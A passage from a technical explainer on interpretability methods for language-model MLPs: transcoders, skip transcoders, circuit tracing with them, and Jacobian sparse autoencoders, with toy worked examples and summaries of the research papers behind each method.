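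The transcoder has the form of a standard MLP, but is wider and sparser. It is a longer list of "if this, add that" rules, only a few of which apply at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues used 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small, 32 times the 768 dimensions of its residual stream. Training on 60 million tokens took about half an hour on one GPU, and about three and a half hours for Pythia-1.4B, the largest model they tried.

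Later projects train for much longer. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, used 10 billion tokens in most of their experiments, with a TopK rule in place of the penalty. Unlike in SAE training, they start a transcoder's decoder at zero, so at first it outputs the same vector for every token. Starting the encoder and decoder as transposes of each other makes sense only when the output should equal the input. They also leave the lengths of the decoder vectors free instead of fixing them at 1.

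Two groups had already proposed this idea. In *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, Marks and Mueller (2023) described "MLP stretchers", which predict an MLP's output from its input through a wide sparse layer. They credited the suggestion to Max Li. It was motivated by the view that a feature is whatever would have its own neuron in a large enough network, which is close to the definition Elhage and colleagues favoured in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Marks and Mueller wrote that the resulting dictionaries "seemed decent", but they did not pursue them.

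A few months later, Templeton and colleagues reported experiments with three variants in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first predicted the activations of the MLP's neurons from the values just before the nonlinearity. The second, now called a transcoder, predicted the MLP's output from the residual stream before it. The third did the same for an attention layer. The two MLP variants produced interpretable latents, though the team could not say whether these were better or worse than an SAE's. The team did see a large advantage for tracing circuits, because the encoder vectors act directly on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, and later layers read directly what the decoder vectors write.

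### A connection that stays the same on every input

Suppose we want to know how much an earlier latent contributes to a later one, with an MLP between them. The SAE estimate from the previous section uses a derivative through the MLP, and this derivative changes with the input. In the toy MLP, where $y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$, the derivative of $y_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is 1 at $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 1)$ but 0 at $(0.3, 0.2)$.

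A transcoder divides the route into stages. Take a latent $k$ in the transcoder of some later layer, with encoder vector $e_k$ and bias $c_k$. Its activation is $\text{ReLU}(e_k \cdot x + c_k)$, where $x$ is the input to that layer's MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the contribution of an earlier latent as follows:

1. Assume that latent $k$ is active, so that the ReLU changes nothing, and set the bias aside. What remains is $e_k \cdot x$.
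2. Because the residual stream is a sum, the dot product splits into one term for each earlier part of the model. An earlier MLP with output $y$ contributes $e_k \cdot y$.
3. If that MLP's transcoder is accurate, replace $y$ with the transcoder's output, $b + \sum_i z_i d_i$.
4. The contribution of latent $i$ is then

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_k)$$

The strength $z_i$ varies from token to token, but the dot product $d_i \cdot e_k$ depends only on the trained transcoders, so a researcher can compute it without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues call this dot product input-invariant.

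Two latents reproduce the toy MLP exactly. Latent A has encoder vector (1, 1), bias −1 and decoder vector (1, 0), so it computes the rough AND. Latent B has encoder vector (1, 0), no bias and decoder vector (0, 1), so it computes the copy. Suppose an earlier latent writes $x_1$, with decoder vector (1, 0) and strength $x_1$. Its fixed connection to latent A is $(1, 0) \cdot (1, 1) = 1$.

| Input | Derivative of $y_1$ with respect to $x_1$ | Fixed connection to A | Contribution of $x_1$ to A | Everything else, including the bias | Activation of A |
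|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.2) | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |

The connection is the same in both rows. On the second input, $x_1$ pushes latent A towards activating, but the total of −0.5 is too low. At (0.3, 0.6), the total would be −0.1, so the transcoder also shows when A almost activates, which an SAE on $y$ cannot detect.

The dependence on the input now lies in which latents are active and how strongly. This is an improvement because a person can try to describe when a latent is active, whereas a derivative is just a number.

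The same algebra applies to the neurons of a standard MLP. Each neuron also adds a multiple of a fixed vector $v_j$, whose dot product with the input vector $w_k$ of a later neuron is also fixed. Transcoders have the advantage of fewer active units, which are also easier to interpret. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and almost all of them are at least slightly active on every token because the nonlinearity is smooth. One transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues trained on Pythia-410M had an average of 44 active latents. Transcoders have a further advantage in gated MLPs. A gated neuron multiplies two values computed from its input with different weight vectors, so no single dot product describes what it receives from an earlier neuron. A transcoder for the same MLP still has one encoder vector per latent.

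### What the fixed term leaves out

A large dot product between two latents means that the earlier one, if active, raises the later one's pre-activation. Whether the later latent activates also depends on its threshold, which the formula omits by assuming that the latent is already active, and on everything else in the residual stream: the token's embedding, the attention heads' outputs, the other latents, and whatever part of each MLP's output its transcoder failed to reproduce. Some of these contributions may be negative and cancel the earlier latent's effect. Two latents could also have a large dot product but never be active in the same text.

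This account also omits normalization. GPT-2 and Pythia rescale the stream vector by a factor that depends on its length. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this factor as a constant and estimate it by comparing the vector's length before and after normalization. The actual factor differs between tokens, so the connection in a real model is fixed only up to this scale. On any one token, though, the factor is the same for everything the MLP reads, so it does not change which direct contributions are largest.

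Attention makes things harder. Latents often affect later latents on other tokens, through an attention head that copies information from an earlier position to the current one. For a latent $i$ on token $s$ and a later latent $k$ on token $t$, the contribution through one head is

$$A_{ts}\; z_i \,\big(e_k \cdot W_{OV}\, d_i\big)$$

where $A_{ts}$ is how much the head attends from $t$ to $s$, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's matrix for the information that it moves. The bracket is again fixed by the weights. But $A_{ts}$ depends on the text in a complicated way, through a comparison of the two tokens' residual streams, and the method takes it as given. A circuit found in this way can show *what* a head moved. It can't explain why the head attended to that token, or which latents caused it to.

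To find a whole circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one active latent on one token and compute how much each earlier latent, attention head and embedding contributes to it. They keep the few largest contributors, repeat the calculation for each of those, and merge the resulting paths into a graph. The search is greedy, so it can miss a path that begins with a weak step and matters only in combination with others.

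### De-embeddings

The fixed connection has a useful special case at the very start of the model, where the residual stream holds only the token's embedding. If $W_E$ is the matrix with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary as its columns, then

$$W_E^{\top} e_i$$

is a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. Each number is the amount that the token's embedding contributes directly to latent $i$. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list the latent's de-embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are endings of European surnames, most of them Polish, which suggests that the latent detects such surnames. No one had to run the model to learn this.

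De-embeddings are most informative in the first layer, where the MLP's input is still mostly the token's own embedding. In later layers, latents respond increasingly to the outputs of attention and earlier MLPs. To interpret a later-layer latent, a researcher can find the first-layer latents with the strongest fixed connections to it and read their de-embeddings instead.

### Explaining a latent without seeing the text

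Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages where it is most active, which invites confirmation bias. Someone who has seen a latent activate on citations will tend to find a circuit about citations and ignore any parts of it that don't fit. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore chose nine latents at random from the transcoder for the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and tried to work out what each one does without reading any text that activated it. They could refer to passages and tokens by their index numbers, compute activations and circuits, and use anything derived from the weights alone, including de-embeddings.

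One of the nine was tc8[355], latent 355 in the transcoder for layer 8 (counting from 0). The researchers picked a passage in which it was strongly active on token 37 and traced its circuit.

- On token 37 itself, two first-layer latents contributed strongly, and both had variants of the semicolon at the top of their de-embeddings. A latent in layer 6 also contributed, and its strongest fixed connections came from the same two latents.
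- On token 36, a latent with the de-embeddings "1973", "1971", "1967" and "1966" contributed through attention.
- On token 35, there was a contribution from the layer 6 latent tc6[21046]. Its strongest fixed connections came from one latent for Eastern European surnames and another for English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins".
- On token 31, the contributing latent had an opening bracket at the top of its de-embeddings.

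The pattern was an opening bracket, something unknown, a surname, a year and a semicolon. A second passage gave a similar result, along with a latent for words such as "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The researchers guessed that tc8[355] detects semicolons in academic citations, then looked at the text and found they were right. The original passage contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

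The first section raised the question of whether an effect of Polish surnames on one sentence would extend to English ones. The surname latent is also an example of how we can use a fixed connection to find out. For tc6[21046], the weights indicate that both kinds of surname contribute, and we can learn this without an English surname in the passage.

The reconstruction was slightly wrong about token 35, which the positions in the passage imply was the comma after "Poeck" and not part of the name. By layer 6, attention had presumably moved information about the surname to the comma, and the researchers read this as a surname token. They noticed afterwards that their circuits had never identified a comma, so they tested whether it mattered. Latent tc8[355] had an activation of 12.5 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.1 without the comma. When they replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the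 comma still made little difference, but the activation fell by more than half, to 4.9 in both cases.

A more serious loss involved tc8[235], which the researchers guessed was active on past-tense synonyms of "to catch". It was in fact active only on "caught", and mainly as a participle. Its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLPs, these values became 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders had weakened a distinction that the model makes sharply, and a circuit built from them could not fully explain it.

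First-layer latents are usually specific to one token, so knowing which are active is close to reading the text. In seven of the nine studies, the researchers also did not allow themselves to use this information. Their table lists five successes, two mostly successful studies and two failures. Both failures were among the seven stricter studies. In one, they guessed that a latent was specific to biology as a subject of study, but it was active on many scientific subjects. In the other, they found several passages about estimated quantities and proposed phrases like "with a total estimated", but the latent responded to the local context more broadly.

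The researchers graded their own guesses, and in one of the successes they correctly concluded that a latent was largely uninterpretable. They also tested only nine latents, all from a single layer of a small model. But the test is harder to pass by accident than the usual one, and most of the guesses were close to correct.

### The greater-than circuit

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns most of the probability to two-digit endings above 37. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced much of this behaviour to the MLP in layer 10, which they analysed neuron by neuron. Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore check their method against this earlier analysis.

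On a single prompt, their algorithm also led to layer 10, where the important latents received information about the year through head 1 of the preceding attention layer. They then ran all 100 prompts with starting years from 1700 to 1799 and selected the layer 10 latents whose strength varied most. The strongest fixed connections to these latents through the same head came from first-layer latents with two-digit numbers among their top de-embeddings. This is a good sign, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, and the calculation wasn't restricted to them.

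To see what the latents write, the researchers computed how much each decoder vector raises or lowers the logit of every two-digit token. A logit is the score the model converts into a probability. Each of the three latents whose strengths varied most responds to starting years in a certain range, raises the logits of years after that range and lowers those of years before it.

They then compared the latents with the MLP's own neurons. The performance measure was

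$$\sum_{y' > y} p_{y'} - \sum_{y' \le y} p_{y'}$$

where $y$ is the starting year and the $p_{y'}$ are the probabilities of the two-digit endings, rescaled to sum to 1. A model that gives 90% of this probability to later years and 10% to the rest scores 0.8. The researchers ranked the latents and the neurons by how much their strength varied across the 100 prompts, kept the top $k$ of each, set the others in that layer to zero and measured the average score.

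With fewer than 24 units, the latents did better than the neurons. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do the same. The score fell sharply when the 24th latent, tc10[5315], was added, so the researchers plotted the results again without it. Even then, the transcoder never reached the original model's full performance.

Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that tc10[5315] may do harm because it raises the logits of all the years about equally. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score uses only the relative probabilities of the two-digit tokens, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves those unchanged. Either the small differences between years matter, or the latent has an indirect effect. For instance, if it adds a large vector to the residual stream, the final normalization could shrink the other latents' contributions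 and bring the years' probabilities closer together.

The experiment, which compares a few transcoder latents with the same number of neurons, supports the claim that the latents describe this circuit more compactly. It is weaker evidence that the description is correct, because removing a latent after finding that it hurts the score makes the fit look better than it was. A short list of latents could also reproduce a behaviour through a different mechanism from the one in the MLP.

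### Skip transcoders

A sparse transcoder has trouble imitating an MLP because the MLP responds to changes in many directions at once. Fix the set $S$ of latents that are active on some token, and consider only inputs close enough that the set stays the same. The transcoder is then

$$\text{TC}(x) = b + \sum_{i \in S} (e_i \cdot x + c_i)\, d_i$$

and its Jacobian is $\sum_{i \in S} d_i e_i^{\top}$. Each term is a matrix of rank 1, so with $k$ active latents the sum has rank at most $k$. In Pythia-160M the residual stream has 768 dimensions. With $k = 32$, there are at least 736 independent directions in which a small change to the input has no effect on the transcoder's output. The MLP itself has no such limit. With ReLU neurons it is also linear near any given input, but hundreds of neurons may be on, and the rank of its Jacobian can be much higher.

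Paulo and colleagues therefore added a linear path from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same for every token and can have full rank. Training starts with both $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_{\text{dec}}$ at the MLP's average output. Paulo and colleagues think that with the linear path, the latents don't have to reproduce the part of the MLP that is a linear map. In their experiments, it made the increase in loss smaller without lowering automated interpretability scores.

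The toy MLP shows both what the linear path achieves and what it hides. At (1, 1) its Jacobian has rank 2, so a transcoder with one active latent cannot match it. But for inputs between 0 and 1, the second output is just $x_1$. A skip matrix can do the copying, and a single ReLU latent can do the AND:

$$W_{\text{skip}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + W_{\text{skip}}\, x$$

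This skip transcoder reproduces the layer's output exactly, but someone who interprets it by reading its latents will find the AND and miss that the layer also copies $x_1$.

The same gap is much larger in a real model. For Pythia-160M, $W_{\text{skip}}$ contains 589,824 numbers and acts on every token. It has no units that switch on and off, so there are no top examples to inspect. Automated interpretability scores don't cover it either, because they rate only latents. Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to future work. They suggest using singular value decomposition to find the matrix's most important directions, or comparing the matrix with the best linear approximation of the MLP.

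The linear path is less of an obstacle to tracing circuits. Through it, an earlier latent with decoder vector $d_i$ affects a later latent with weight $e_k \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\, d_i$, another fixed number. The path does add routes, since an effect can now cross each intermediate layer through either its latents or its linear path. Paulo and colleagues expect skip transcoders to be better for circuits because of their lower error, but they did not test this.

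The skip path can also be used to cover the residual stream. If $f(x)$ predicts what the MLP adds, then adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ makes $f(x)$ predict the stream after the MLP. This narrows the advantage SAEs have because they can be trained anywhere in the model, though the transcoder's latents still describe only what the MLP contributes.

### Circuit tracing with transcoders

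Transcoders are now mainly used to trace how a model arrives at a particular output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used them to test whether Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters prepare for a word before producing it. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first choose "an" instead of "a". The transcoders use ReLU and have 163,840 latents for each MLP.

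Hanna and Ameisen's method, which follows earlier work at Anthropic, builds a modified copy of the model for each prompt. It replaces every MLP with its transcoder and adds an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt, so the copy gives exactly the same output as the original. It then freezes the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on the prompt. The input to each latent is then a linear function of the strengths of the earlier latents, the token embeddings and the error terms, so the method can compute the direct effect of one latent on another exactly, given the frozen values. These effects form a graph that runs from the input tokens through the latents to the predicted token. They compute connections for at most 7,500 latents, remove the weak ones, and group latents with similar meanings by hand. Building a graph takes from a few seconds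 for the smallest model to a minute or two for the largest.

In Qwen3-14B, the graph for the accountant prompt contained latents for "accountant" that were active before the model had produced the article and fed into latents that promote "an". To test whether the "accountant" latents mattered, Hanna and Ameisen changed their strengths and added the resulting difference to the real MLPs' outputs. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had been wrong, while multiplying randomly chosen latents did not. There was almost no effect when the correct article was "a", which the models favour anyway. The effects were much weaker when the other latents were held fixed, so the "accountant" latents seem to work largely through the ones that promote an article.

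The results were more modest for rhyming couplets. Larger models had latents for the rhyme at the end of the first line, and changing these often changed the rhyme at the end of the second. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models represent a rhyme early but seldom build the line around it.

Such a graph gives only limited support for claims about the MLPs. It matches the original model exactly because of the error terms, which would make up the difference however poor the transcoders were. The interventions do test the real model, but only the effect of adding a latent's decoder vector to an MLP's output. They would give the same result if the latent correctly described what the MLP writes but not what causes the MLP to write it. Each graph also describes only one prompt, using the full contributions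 $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_k)$, so the claims about all inputs that first motivated Dunefsky and colleagues are less central here.

Some circuit tracing uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the input of one MLP but has a separate decoder vector for the output of that MLP and of every later one. All the layers are trained together. If several successive MLPs strengthen the same feature, one latent can represent the whole process, whereas ordinary transcoders would need a latent in each layer. According to Hanna and Ameisen, cross-layer transcoders are generally sparser at the same level of error but take more compute to train and more memory to run. They also don't show what each layer does by itself, since a latent that reads at layer 3 may represent computation that the model does at layer 7.

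Which models researchers can study in this way depends on which transcoders have been published. Besides those in Gemma Scope 2, the Qwen3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used are public and work with circuit-tracer, an open-source library for building the graphs. Paulo and colleagues released skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B. Hanna and Ameisen cite the shortage of open transcoders for large models as a main reason circuit studies above 8 billion parameters are still rare. They also point to recent work suggesting that circuit tracing may be possible with neurons alone, which would remove the need to train transcoders.

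## Jacobian SAEs: which input features determine which output features

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a new network, while a JSAE leaves the MLP in place between its two SAEs. The two SAEs are trained together to make each output latent depend on only a few input latents.

### The case for sparse connections

Farnik and colleagues, who presented JSAEs at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, compare understanding an MLP to understanding computer code. A Python function that takes 5 arguments is usually understandable, but one that takes 32,000 is nearly impossible to reason about, even if the arguments have clear names. Similarly, they argue, readable latents are not enough to understand an MLP if each output latent depends on thousands of input latents.

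If the input SAE keeps 32 latents per token, an output latent can depend on at most those 32 on any one token. But the next token activates a different set, so over a large body of text one output latent may depend on thousands of input latents.

They also wanted a method that doesn't start from a task. To find a circuit, a researcher normally chooses a behaviour, collects prompts that show it and defines a measure of success. Nobody can do this for everything a model does. Even the automated search of Marks and colleagues produced a separate circuit for each behaviour. A JSAE trains on ordinary text, and its links are meant to describe everything the layer does.

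All this assumes that the MLP has a sparse description to find. If every output depended on thousands of input features, penalizing the links could only worsen the reconstruction or move the complexity elsewhere, for example by giving the latents more complicated meanings.

### The objective

Let $z^{\text{in}}$ be the list of input latents on a token and $z^{\text{out}}$ the list of output latents. Farnik and colleagues define a function $f_s$ that goes from one to the other:

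$$f_s = \text{Enc}_y \circ \text{MLP} \circ \text{Dec}_x \circ \text{TopK}$$

It runs from right to left. TopK keeps the $k$ largest input latents, and the input SAE's decoder turns them into a vector $\hat{x}$. The real MLP processes $\hat{x}$, and the output SAE's encoder, which has its own TopK step, turns the result into output latents.

The first TopK doesn't change any values, because the input SAE has already set all but $k$ latents to zero, but it makes the derivative with respect to every inactive latent zero. Without it, the Jacobian would include the effect of slightly activating an extra latent, even though the SAE can never have more than $k$ active.

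The loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \left| \frac{\partial z^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial z^{\text{in}}_j} \right|$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms are the ordinary reconstruction errors. The third adds up the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian of $f_s$. Only $k$ latents are active on each side, so at most $k^2$ entries are non-zero, and the third term is $\lambda$ times the average size of an entry between active latents. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss trains two ordinary TopK SAEs side by side.

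The penalty applies to one token at a time, so it favors a pair of SAEs in which each output latent has one strong link per token, even if that link comes from a different input latent each time. Such an output latent would be easy to explain on any one token but would still depend on thousands of input latents across tokens.

### Computing the Jacobian

The third term is feasible to calculate because almost all of the Jacobian's entries are zero. A typical batch might have 1,000 tokens, with 32,000 latents in each dictionary. The Jacobian for one token then has 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a billion, and the batch has about a trillion, which is too many to calculate. But with $k = 32$, only 32 rows and 32 columns contain nonzero entries. That leaves 1,024 entries to calculate per token, or about a million for the batch.

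Standard software could find these entries by automatic differentiation, but it would need $k$ backward passes through the function. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula by hand with the chain rule. To follow it, raise an active input latent $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and track the effect:

1. TopK passes the change on, because latent $j$ is active.
2. The decoder moves $\hat{x}$ by $\varepsilon\, d_j$, where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder vector.
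3. The MLP's first matrix moves the input of neuron $l$ by $\varepsilon\,(w_l \cdot d_j)$, where $w_l$ is the neuron's input vector.
4. The nonlinearity multiplies this by its slope at the neuron's current input $h_l$, which is $\varphi'(h_l)$.
5. The neuron writes the result along its output vector $v_l$.
6. If output latent $i$ is active, it picks up the part of the movement that lies along its encoder vector $e_i$.

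The effect on output latent $i$ is the sum over all the neurons, divided by $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{\partial z^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial z^{\text{in}}_j} = \sum_l (e_i \cdot v_l)\;\varphi'(h_l)\;(w_l \cdot d_j)$$

The entry is zero if either latent is inactive. It is the same quantity that the attribution formula gives for linking two ordinary SAEs, written as a sum over neurons. Each neuron's term can be positive or negative, so an entry may be close to zero either because many terms cancel out or because no neuron connects the two latents.

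To get all the entries at once, let $E$ be the matrix whose rows are the encoder vectors of the $k$ active output latents, and $D$ the matrix whose columns are the decoder vectors of the $k$ active input latents. Then

$$J_{\text{active}} = (E\,W_2)\;\text{diag}\big(\varphi'(h)\big)\;(W_1 D)$$

In Pythia-70M, the residual stream has 512 dimensions and each MLP has 2,048 neurons, so $E\,W_2$ is a 32 × 2,048 matrix and $W_1 D$ is 2,048 × 32. The whole calculation takes three matrix multiplications and a few operations on single numbers.

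The toy MLP, with $y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$, makes a small example. Let each latent stand for one coordinate, on both sides, and let $k = 2$. $E$ and $D$ are then identity matrices, so at $(1, 1)$ the result is the MLP's own Jacobian:

$$J_{\text{active}} = J(1,\,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first output latent has links from both input latents, and the second has one link. The absolute values add up to 3, so the penalty is $\tfrac{3}{4}\lambda$.

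### What the penalty does to a dictionary

The penalty cannot change the MLP, whose weights stay fixed. It can only change the dictionaries. In the toy example, suppose the output latents stay as they are but the two input latents now have the decoder vectors $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. They can still reconstruct every input perfectly, with strengths $x_1 + x_2$ and $\sqrt{2}\,x_1$. The Jacobian at $(1, 1)$ becomes

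$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.71 \\ 1 & -0.71 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each output latent now has exactly one link, and the penalty falls from $0.75\lambda$ to about $0.43\lambda$, but the layer is no simpler. The first neuron used to add $x_1$ and $x_2$, and now the first input latent stands for their sum. The new dictionary is an improvement if the model represents this sum as a feature. Otherwise, the dictionary hides part of the MLP's computation inside a latent.

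The reconstruction terms limit how sparse the links can become. On the input $(1, 0)$, the coordinate dictionary needs one active latent and the new one needs two. If $k$ were 1, the new dictionary would keep only its stronger latent and reconstruct the input as $(1, -1)$. The same conflict arises in a real JSAE, because a dictionary that makes the links sparse may not describe the activations with few latents.

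As with an $L_1$ penalty, the lengths of the decoder vectors also matter. Halving the input SAE's decoder vectors and doubling its latents would halve every Jacobian entry without changing the reconstruction. So would doubling the output SAE's decoder vectors and halving its latents. Farnik and colleagues therefore rescale every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step.

### Training

Their experiments used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained each pair of SAEs on 300 million tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset, with $k = 32$ for both SAEs. For Pythia-410M, each SAE had 64 latents per residual stream dimension, or about 65,000 in total. The default for the smaller models was 32 per dimension, though many of the tests on them also used 64. They phased in the Jacobian term over the first 5% of training.

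Farnik and colleagues first trained the two SAEs in a chain. The input SAE reconstructed $x$, the MLP processed the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the output SAE learned from the result. Training was unstable because every change to the input SAE also changed the output SAE's training data. Early in training, $\hat{x}$ was meaningless, so the output SAE had nothing useful to learn from. The poorly trained output SAE then disrupted the input SAE through the Jacobian term.

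They therefore gave the MLP the real $x$. Both SAEs then learn from activations that occur in the unmodified model, and the researchers also consider this more faithful to the model. A small mismatch remains because $f_s$ starts from the input latents and so passes $\hat{x}$ through the MLP, while the output SAE learns from $\text{MLP}(x)$. How well the links describe the model's real output latents is therefore limited by how well the input SAE reconstructs $x$.

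Training a pair of JSAEs takes only slightly longer than training two ordinary SAEs. On Pythia-70M with 100 million tokens and one consumer graphics card, a pair of JSAEs took 72 minutes to train and a single ordinary SAE took 33, averaged over ten runs of each. Two ordinary SAEs trained one after the other would have taken 66 minutes, so the Jacobian term adds perhaps a tenth to that time.

### Choosing λ

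The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction quality to give up for weaker links. The method doesn't set links between active latents to exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues counted how many of the 1,024 entries have an absolute value above a small threshold, such as 0.01. They trained pairs of SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and compared this count with reconstruction quality and with the model's performance when the SAEs were patched in.

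With a small $\lambda$, the pairs behaved much like ordinary SAEs. When $\lambda$ was above 1, all the quality measures got worse in the two smaller models. At intermediate values, the Jacobian was far sparser and the model's performance was only slightly worse. The best value was about 0.5 for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and about 1 for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. At these settings, the latents had automated interpretability scores similar to those of ordinary SAEs.

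A large $\lambda$ made the output SAE worse but barely changed the input SAE. For Pythia-410M, Farnik and colleagues plotted the average performance score of the two SAEs against sparsity, so a decline in only one of them appears at half its size. This makes the trade-off between performance and sparsity look slightly better than it is. The output SAE's score alone is more informative for someone interested mainly in the MLP's output.

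They leave the reason for the imbalance to future work. It may arise because the Jacobian depends on the input SAE's decoder vectors, which have a fixed length, and the output SAE's encoder vectors, whose length can change. Training can therefore shrink every entry by shortening the output encoder vectors, but the output latents then respond too weakly and reconstruct $y$ badly. This would resemble the shrinkage that an $L_1$ penalty causes in older SAEs. If this is the explanation, part of the fall in the count comes from all entries shrinking, not from fewer links.

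With $\lambda = 1$ in every layer, performance was generally worse in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, and Farnik and colleagues suspect that each layer needs its own settings. In Pythia-70M, adding latents improved reconstruction but also increased the number of dead latents, which grew faster in the output SAE than in the input SAE.

### Reading a pair of linked latents

Interpreting a link in a JSAE requires explaining the input latent, the output latent and the relation between them, whereas an ordinary SAE latent needs only one explanation. To find strong links, Farnik and colleagues ranked pairs of latents by the average absolute value of their Jacobian entry across 10,000 documents of web text. For each of the top 32 pairs, they collected the short passages in which the entry was largest. They published five of these pairs, chosen to show the patterns they had seen.

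One of the five links connects input latent 24720 to output latent 33709 in layer 15 of Pythia-410M. In all 12 of the published passages, both latents appear to be active on the token just before "'t" in a negative contraction, such as "didn", "isn" or "couldn". In one passage, which ends with "although it didn", the Jacobian entry is 0.394, and the input and output latents have strengths of 18.1 and 6.2.

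Multiplying the entry by the input latent's strength gives an attribution estimate of 7.1, which is more than the output latent's entire strength. If the relation is linear, this one input latent accounts for all of the output latent's activation, and everything else combined slightly reduces it. JSAEs are meant to find output latents like this, with a single cause.

It is still unclear what the MLP has done, because both latents have the same description, "negative contraction". The MLP might be strengthening a feature that was already in the residual stream, or it might be writing something new, such as a prediction that "'t" comes next, which would be active on exactly the same tokens. The passages are consistent with both. Knowing which next tokens the output latent's decoder vector makes more likely would help distinguish them.

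Three of the other four pairs have the same problem. Both latents appear to respond to parts of German names in one pair, to "non-" at the start of a word in another, and to food service in the third.

The remaining pair's input latent is weakly active on "there" and strongly active on a following "may" or "would", while its output latent is active on both kinds of token. In the passage "there was nothing else", the Jacobian entry is 0.335, not much lower than for the contractions. But the input latent's strength is only 0.57, so it contributes only about 0.19 of the output latent's strength of 4.7. A large entry means that the output latent is *sensitive* to the input latent, even though the input latent may have contributed very little on that token. The training penalty and the ranking of pairs both use only sensitivity.

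Farnik and colleagues describe the pairs as generally interpretable, but think that interpreting them properly is "very subtle and complex". They had expected a pair's Jacobian entry to correlate with the activations of its two latents, but in a small sample from Pythia-70M the correlations were mostly about 0.1. The passages where a latent is most active therefore don't reliably show where its links are strongest, and a researcher has to examine the Jacobian entry as well as both activations.

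Data on most pairs are also scarce. Of the pairs that were ever active together in Pythia-410M, half were active together six times or fewer in the 10,000 documents. The average was 119 because a few pairs occur very often. Describing a typical link with confidence would therefore require far more text.

Many links are also negative. In all three models, the median pair had an average entry slightly below zero, which means the input latent weakly suppresses the output latent. None of the published descriptions is about suppression, which may well be harder to recognise because it makes an output latent less active than it would otherwise be.

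### Gated MLPs

The published method covers only the standard MLP used in GPT-2 and Pythia. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making MLPs run faster, lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU, a gated MLP. Farnik and colleagues expected that extending JSAEs to gated MLPs would be fairly easy, but no such JSAE appears to have been published as of October 2026.

The formula itself is not the obstacle. For a gated MLP, $y = W_2[\varphi(W_1 x) \odot (P x)]$, let $h = W_1 \hat{x}$ and $u = P\hat{x}$ be the two readings. The product rule gives

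$$J_{\text{active}} = E\,W_2\Big[\text{diag}\big(\varphi'(h) \odot u\big)\,W_1 + \text{diag}\big(\varphi(h)\big)\,P\Big] D$$

The first term describes an input latent's effect through the gate, and the second its effect through the other projection. The calculation needs one more matrix multiplication than before.

The derivative of an output with respect to an input can be zero even when the input matters. For example, a gated neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1)\,x_2$ has a derivative of 0 with respect to $x_1$ and 1 with respect to $x_2$ at the input $(1, 0)$, yet $x_1$ determines whether $x_2$ has any effect. A penalty on derivatives would favor this zero although it hides a dependence. Farnik and colleagues found that most links between input and output features in Pythia are close to linear, which makes the derivative a better guide there, but that finding may not carry over to gated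 neurons, which multiply two values together.

The right $\lambda$ would probably change as well, because the penalty depends on the absolute size of the derivatives. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of how models behave during chain-of-thought reasoning, measured the Jacobian of SwiGLU layers. In every layer, the MLP magnified small changes in at least one direction, and in all but the first few layers it magnified them on average. There is no obvious reason to expect a coefficient tuned on Pythia to work in such a model.

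### TopK, normalization and attention

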